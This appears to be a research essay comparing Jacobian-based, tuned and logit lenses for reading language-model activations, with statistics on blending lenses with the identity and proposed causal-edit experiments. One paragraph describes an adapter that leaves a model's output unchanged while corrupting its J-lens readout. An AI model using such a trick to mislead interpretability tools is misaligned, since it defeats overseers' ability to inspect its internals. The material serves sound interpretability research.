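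The R-lens's developers tested how often an intermediate concept appeared among each lens's top ten words. The R-lens did better than the J-lens on every model except the smallest ordinary model and the smallest mixture-of-experts model, a type that uses only some of its parameters for each token. Its advantage grew with model size and was largest for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a mixture-of-experts model with 284 billion parameters. In a sentence about Michael Jordan's sport, the R-lens ranked "basketball" highly on the word "Jordan" at layer 4, while the J-lens did so only at layer 20.

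A more visible word could still be irrelevant to the model's reasoning, so the team also ran ablation tests. On 30 multi-step questions, they removed each lens's direction for the intermediate concept from the model's vectors at the second-to-last position and measured how much accuracy fell. In nearly all models, removing the R-lens's direction lowered accuracy much more than removing the J-lens's or the logit lens's. The exceptions were two smaller mixture-of-experts models when the team changed only the first half of the layers. So in most cases the R-lens identified directions that the model used.

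This points to a bias in the ordinary Jacobian, but lower variance may also have contributed to the improvement. The altered rules remove terms that can change sharply from one context to another, so each text's matrix may be less noisy. Fitting both lenses on each of two separate halves of the texts would show how much of the improvement comes from lower variance.

### Weighting groups of Jacobians

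The J++-lens, which Kola Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey introduced in 2026, combines a similar backward pass with a new kind of average. Petrowitsch and colleagues describe the method. It sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters of similar vectors and averages the Jacobians within each cluster. The lens is then a weighted sum of the eight matrices:

J++ = w₁J₁ + w₂J₂ + … + w₈J₈

The weights come from tasks with a known hidden step. For example, when a prompt asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, the lens should show "heart". Clusters with incoherent readings get small or negative weights. Petrowitsch and colleagues used a version for Qwen3.5-4B whose Jacobians needed only 64 prompts.

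Unequal weights usually increase sampling error. Suppose the clusters are the same size, their matrices are equally noisy and their errors are independent. If the weights add up to 1, the variance is proportional to the sum of their squares, which is smallest when all eight weights are equal. With five weights of 0.5 and three of −0.5, the variance is 16 times that of the plain average. The method can lower the variance only if some clusters are much noisier than others and get little weight. Otherwise, any improvement must come from a reduction in bias that outweighs the extra noise.

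The weights can also change the identity's share. If each cluster's matrix is I + D_i, the lens equals

(w₁ + … + w₈) I + w₁D₁ + … + w₈D₈

Negative weights subtract some of the identity along with the unwanted part of D_i. Adding the identity as a ninth matrix, with its own weight fitted to the tasks, would set its share separately. A large ninth weight would show that these readings benefit from blending in the identity, but it would not show whether the benefit comes from lower variance or lower bias.

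## How to tell whether a blend helps for the statistical reason

Adding the identity can improve a lens for at least five reasons, and shrinkage theory describes only the first, which is that the identity may reduce the effect of sampling noise in the fitted map. The identity may also cancel a systematic error that more data would not remove, correct the map's scale, or supply a second readout whose mistakes differ from the fitted map's. Finally, it may move the current token and other common tokens back up the ranking, which can improve a score without showing anything new about the layer.

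| Cause of the gain | Best weight as the fitting data grow | What should work as well as the blend |
|---|---|---|
| Lower variance | Falls toward zero | The fitted map with more text |
| Cancelled bias | Levels off above zero | A fitted map without that bias |
| Restored scale | Levels off above zero | The fitted map after rescaling |
| Two different readouts | Levels off above zero | An average of the two lenses' scores |
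| Return of familiar tokens | Levels off above zero | A fixed bonus for those tokens |

### More text, other layers, noisier directions

Rearranging the rule V/(V + B) gives

(1 − a)/a = B/V

For the J-lens, V is inversely proportional to the number of independent texts, so with ten times as many, the ratio of the fitted map's weight to the identity's should be ten times as large. A bias in the fitted map limits how large this ratio can get. The table extends the earlier comparison between an unbiased fit and one whose bias is orthogonal to the identity's error.

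| Amount of text | Best weight, unbiased fit | Best weight, biased fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| 10× | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| 100× | 0.029 | 0.35 |
| 1,000× | 0.003 | 0.33 |

The smallest sample is too small to separate the two explanations, but ten times as much text is enough. The range of sizes has to be wide because even the largest sample won't reveal a bias much smaller than its sampling noise.

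Half-sample estimates provide a second test, because they predict a weight for every layer. If variance is the only cause of the gain, the predicted weight should equal the best weight on held-out text at each layer. A correlation between the two across layers would be weak evidence. In the J-lens, both sampling error and the systematic error that Yan and colleagues measured tend to be smaller in layers closer to the output, so the two weights could rise and fall together even if bias caused the gain. A bias at right angles to the identity's error would make the best weight higher than the predicted one.

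If the blend helps by reducing variance, the noisiest directions should also gain most. Ostrow and colleagues' context coherence can help identify them, since directions with low coherence have high sampling error. But averaging also cancels real responses along these directions, and blending in the identity can restore those responses at any sample size. A large gain in the least coherent directions is therefore evidence of variance reduction only if it shrinks as the amount of text grows.

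A bias can also be deliberate. *How to track your tangent space* describes a small adapter, trained for Llama 3.2 3B, that changes how the model responds to vectors it never produces in practice. On a sentence ending in "banana", the adapter left the model's greedy continuation unchanged but moved "banana" down to 83rd place in the J-lens readout and the unrelated word "toaster" up to first. Fitting the J-lens on more text would not correct this. The logit lens uses no derivatives, so a change confined to the derivatives cannot affect it. Blending in the logit lens could therefore help for a reason unrelated to sampling.

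### Scale, second readouts and familiar tokens

Multiplying the whole fitted map by a constant changes its squared error but not the words that a lens without an offset reads out. So if the best constant lowers the squared error as much as the blend does, the blend's gain came from vector length and will not improve those words.

Uneven scale is a more serious possibility. If a few over-amplified directions cause the poor readings, as the blog post on GPT-2 medium suggested, capping the largest singular values without blending in the identity should improve the readings as much as the blend does.

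The second-readout explanation is close to cancelled bias, since in both the gain comes from errors that partly offset each other and would remain even with unlimited data. They differ in how much the gain depends on using the identity in particular. If it comes from combining any two lenses with different mistakes, then averaging their scores after normalizing each separately should work about as well as averaging their matrices. Replacing the identity with another lens of similar accuracy, such as one from a different layer, should also work.

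Familiar tokens are a problem because the vector at a token often still contains that token. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) asked the 34-layer model Gemma-3-4B-it for the capital of the state containing Dallas and applied the J-lens at the word "Dallas". "Texas" was among the top five words from layer 6, but "Dallas" stayed on top until layer 27. Adding the identity might raise "Dallas" further and bring up other words for the token that push "Texas" out of the top five.

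Two corrections would expose this kind of gain. One removes the current token from the list before ranking the rest. The other subtracts each word's average score over held-out text, which takes away the advantage of words that score well everywhere. Frequency accounted for much of the logit lens's apparent success in the first layer of GPT-2 small, so a blend that beats the J-lens there is weak evidence of improvement unless both corrections have been applied.

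### When a lower error gives a worse reading

Shrinkage is designed to minimise squared error, but people who use a lens look at the ranking of words. Lower squared error does not always give a better ranking, as the following example shows. The vectors have three entries, and the vocabulary has three words, with unembedding rows (1, 0, 0) for "Texas", (0, 1, 0) for "Dallas" and (0.6, 0.6, 0) for "city". The third entry of a vector therefore has no effect on the ranking.

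| | Vector | Squared error | Texas | city | Dallas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer | (2, 1, 7) | 0 | 2 | 1.8 | 1 |
| Fitted lens | (2, 1, 4) | 9 | 2 | 1.8 | 1 |
| Logit lens | (0, 3, 8) | 9 | 0 | 1.8 | 3 |
| Even blend | (1, 2, 6) | 3 | 1 | 1.8 | 2 |

The even blend has the lowest squared error of any blend, a third of either lens's error. But the fitted lens ranks the words correctly, while the blend moves "Texas" from first place to last. The fitted lens's error is all in the third entry, which doesn't affect the ranking. The blend reduces that error but adds smaller errors to the two entries that determine the ranking. A few very large coordinates, like those in Pythia 12B, could cause the same problem in a real model if the unembedding gives them little weight.

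KL divergence would reveal the mistake. With RMSNorm's learned constants set to one, the divergence from the final distribution is about 0.002 for the fitted lens and 0.021 for the blend.

A reading with lower KL divergence can in turn be worse at finding intermediate concepts. *How to track your tangent space* compares several readings of Qwen2.5-7B on six sets of prompts with known concepts. Each reading uses either the average J-lens matrix or the prompt's exact Jacobian, and applies it either to the full vector or to a projection that keeps only the directions in which the vector would change if the prompt's words changed slightly. The concept rank below is the median for each set, averaged over the six sets. Lower is better in both columns.

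| Matrix and vector | KL from the model's output | Concept rank |
|---|---|---|
| Average, full vector | 10.43 | 462 |
| Average, projected vector | 9.29 | 137 |
| Exact, full vector | 6.76 | 466 |
| Exact, projected vector | 5.74 | 616 |

Someone choosing the reading with the lowest KL divergence would pick the last of the four, which has the worst concept rank. The second ranks the concepts more than four times as high. A large improvement in predicting the output can therefore accompany a worse ranking of the concepts, though none of these readings is a blend with the identity.

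### Do tuned lenses skip to the answer?

Petrowitsch and colleagues report a related criticism of the tuned lens from Gurnee's team, who argue that its training objective is correlational rather than causal, and that it tends to skip to the final answer on prompts with an unstated intermediate step.

The training loss gives a reason to expect this. Suppose a vector contains both "Texas" and "Austin", and the model will answer "Austin" with near certainty. A lens that splits its probability evenly between the two words has a KL divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while one that shows only "Austin" has a divergence near zero. Training therefore suppresses the intermediate step, "Texas", even where the vector contains it. The lens can also learn that "Texas" in the middle of a question about capitals usually leads to "Austin", and show "Austin" before the model has computed it. More data would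 only make the lens better at this. A blend that brings "Texas" back would be cancelling a bias, so its best weight should level off above zero as the data grows.

The reply is that a tuned lens is meant to predict the output. Pettyjohn and colleagues treat the two kinds of lens as complementary. The J-lens shows what a vector represents locally, through the effect of a small change, while a trained lens such as the tuned lens recovers the model's eventual output. On this view, skipping a step is a fault only if someone uses the tuned lens to look for steps.

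Some evidence also suggests that tuned lenses can reveal steps in a computation. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) traces how a small model completes a phrase about the "best of times" with "worst". The logit lens showed the relevant computation only in layers 9 to 11, while the tuned lens showed it about six layers earlier, including a unit in layer 5 that decodes to "opposite". But this is a single example, and a unit in layer 3 already promoted the answer, "worst", before "opposite" appeared. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, tuned lenses also beat the model's own predictions, which a lens that merely copied the final answer could not have done.

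The order in which words appear at one position doesn't settle the dispute, because the model can use the intermediate step at another. Zahedi and colleagues used the J-lens on two-step questions like the one about Dallas. At the last token of questions about US cities, the state appeared before its capital 92% of the time. For cities elsewhere, the capital appeared no later than the country in 77% of cases, as it might if the model had memorised a shortcut. But when they changed the country at the city's own token, the model gave the new country's capital in 98% of trials.

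A fairer test would check whether the tuned lens lists the step at positions where an edit has shown that the model relies on it. This would also show whether the identity is the right thing to mix in. At the US city's token, the state was typically in the J-lens's top five from layer 7, but in the logit lens's top five only from layer 22. Between those layers, mixing some of the J-lens into a tuned lens is more likely to recover the step than mixing in the identity.

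### Controls from research on probes

Researchers faced a similar problem with probes, simple classifiers trained to predict a property of a text from a model's activations. A probe may succeed because the activations represent the property or because the probe itself has learned a pattern. Barez and colleagues describe a 2019 control task by John Hewitt and Percy Liang that trains the same kind of probe on random labels. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

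A similar control works for a regression lens. It pairs each document's middle-layer vectors with the later layers' updates, r, from an unrelated document, then fits a map to these mismatched pairs. The true deviation from the identity is now zero, so any fitted deviation is noise, and a sound rule for the blend weight should return a value close to 1. Swapping whole documents keeps the repetition within each text, so the control also exposes rules that wrongly treat tokens as independent.

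For concept scores, a plausible wrong answer is the natural control. Zahedi and colleagues looked for the final answer in the model's vectors before it had written any reasoning. For questions about a single fact, the right answer was the J-lens's top word at some point in 92% of cases, while a wrong answer of the same kind was on top in at most 5%. For puzzles about ordering objects, the right answer was on top in only 5% of cases and a wrong one in 16% to 20%, so the right answer's occasional appearance wasn't informative. A blend should likewise raise the right concept's score more than that of a similar wrong one.

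Even a selective result may reflect little more than associations between words. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) repeated several well-known probe studies with static word vectors, which give each word the same vector in every context. For places around the world, these vectors explained 50% to 59% of the variance in latitude and longitude, compared with about 87% for Llama-2-7B's activations. Vectors for specific Wikipedia entries explained 79% for the places they covered. Barenholtz concludes that successful decoding alone can't distinguish a representation of the world from associations between words.

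Barenholtz also subtracted from Llama-2's activations the part that static vectors could predict. The variance a probe could explain fell from 88% to between 27% and 39%. It barely changed in two controls, which removed the same amount of variance along random directions or used static vectors that belonged to the wrong places. The drop therefore depended on which information was removed, not just on how much the activations changed.

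A lens can also have a static baseline, which is its output on the average of the "Dallas" vectors from many unrelated texts. If a blend raises "Texas" as much for this average as for the vector in the actual question, it has made an association easier to see but has shown nothing about how the model is handling that question. The model may still use the association, but only an edit can test that.

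### An experiment

Experiments on three models would cover most of the open questions. GPT-2 medium takes little compute and is the only one with a reported J-lens blend. Gemma-3-4B-it has public J-lenses, and results on it could be compared with Zahedi and colleagues' edits. Qwen3-8B is larger, and earlier work scored several versions of its J-lens on both prediction and concepts. The experiments would test both a J-lens and a regression lens at five evenly spaced layers in each model.

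The sample size is easy to vary with the J-lens, because one can store each text's average Jacobian and then average any subset. Computing these Jacobians in GPT-2 medium for two separate sets of 1,024 texts would take about 12.5 hours on one GPU, at the speed reported for 128-token passages. The same matrices give fits on 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 texts, with many repetitions at the smaller sizes. One could use the small fits, where sampling error is large, to test whether V/(V + B) predicts the weight, and the large fits to test whether the weight levels off as the sample grows.

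Current practice falls within this range. *Silent Dissent* (2026) uses a J-lens fitted on 100 sequences for an instruction-tuned Gemma model, because the available public lens came from the base model. Using the base model's lens would have added a bias, so every lens in the experiment should be fitted on the exact model it reads.

The regression lens needs more data, with one token from each document to keep the examples independent. GPT-2 medium's hidden states have 1,024 entries, so if the identity's error equals the noise, the best weight on the identity would be about 0.5 with 2,048 tokens, 0.13 with 8,192, 0.03 with 32,768 and 0.008 with 131,072.

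The grid of weights should run from −0.2 to 1 in steps of 0.05, with extra values near zero. Negative weights are included to detect maps that are already too close to the identity. Fitting the maps, choosing the weight and reporting the results would each use a different set of documents, and the sets would not overlap. A fourth set, in another language or in computer code, would show whether the chosen weight also works on that kind of text.

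Each fitted map would also be blended with four control targets:

- **Zero** should lower the squared error but leave the order of words unchanged in a lens without an offset.
- **A scaled identity** should give the same readings as the ordinary identity at a converted weight, which checks the code.
- **A random rotation** should barely help. If W* and the rotation both have length 1, and V and B are both 0.1, the best weight is about 0.05 for the rotation and 0.5 for the identity.
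- **A neighbouring layer's map**, fitted on separate text, should help in small samples if variance is the cause. It probably shares most of the fitted map's bias, so if only the identity still helps in large samples, the cause is more likely to be bias.

The R-lens would also be a useful comparison. In most tests, ablating its directions affected the model more than ablating the J-lens's. If blending corrects a bias in the ordinary Jacobian, the best blend for an R-lens fitted on plenty of text should include less of the identity than one for a J-lens.

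Each blend's readings would get three scores: squared error, KL divergence and the rank of a known intermediate concept. *Silent Dissent* has a sensible rule for ranking names that span several tokens. The rule uses the best rank among the first tokens of the name's main words, and drops any token that two candidates share.

### Testing whether the model uses the word

The last measure is causal. For a word with unembedding row u, the blend gives the following direction in the middle layer, where Jᵀ is the transpose of the J-lens matrix:

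(1 − a) Jᵀu + a u

Zahedi and colleagues tested the two ends of this range with an edit they call a swap. If o and n are the directions for an old and a new word, each scaled to length 1, the edited vector is

h − (h·o) o + s |h·o| n

where s sets the strength. The edit removes the old word's component and adds a multiple of its size along the new word's direction. To make the model answer "Tokyo" instead of "Paris", for example, they swapped "France" for "Japan" at the country's own token. At layer 20 this worked for 73% of country pairs with J-lens directions and 2% with logit-lens directions. Random edits of the same size never worked.

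The logit lens did better at a different edit, which pushes the last token's vector directly toward a chosen answer. Its directions succeeded at least 90% of the time from layers 6 to 8 onward, depending on the task, while the J-lens directions reached that rate only from layers 22 to 30. Scoring blends on how well they set the next word would therefore tend to favour the identity, while scoring them on what later tokens use would tend to favour the J-lens. The two lenses' directions for the same word are nearly at right angles in early layers, with an average cosine of 0.06 at layer 8. An even mixture would be about 43° from each, so results for the two lenses alone are weak evidence about the blends between them.

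The edits must also be made at the right position. "Texas" was readable both at "Dallas" and, from layer 23, at the last token of the question. Swapping the state at the city's token gave the new state's capital in 92% of trials, but the same swap at the last token did so in at most 8%. A blend that made "Texas" clearer at the last token would raise any reading score, even though swapping the state there rarely gives the new state's capital.

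A swap can fail even when the model uses the information, because the lens's direction may capture only part of it. Zahedi and colleagues therefore also copied the whole vector from a matching prompt about another country or city. For antonyms and translations, swaps succeeded at most 7% of the time with either lens, while copying the whole vector succeeded 80% to 88% of the time. If a blend closed part of that gap, and still did so as the fitting sample grew, its direction would be better for a reason other than lower variance.
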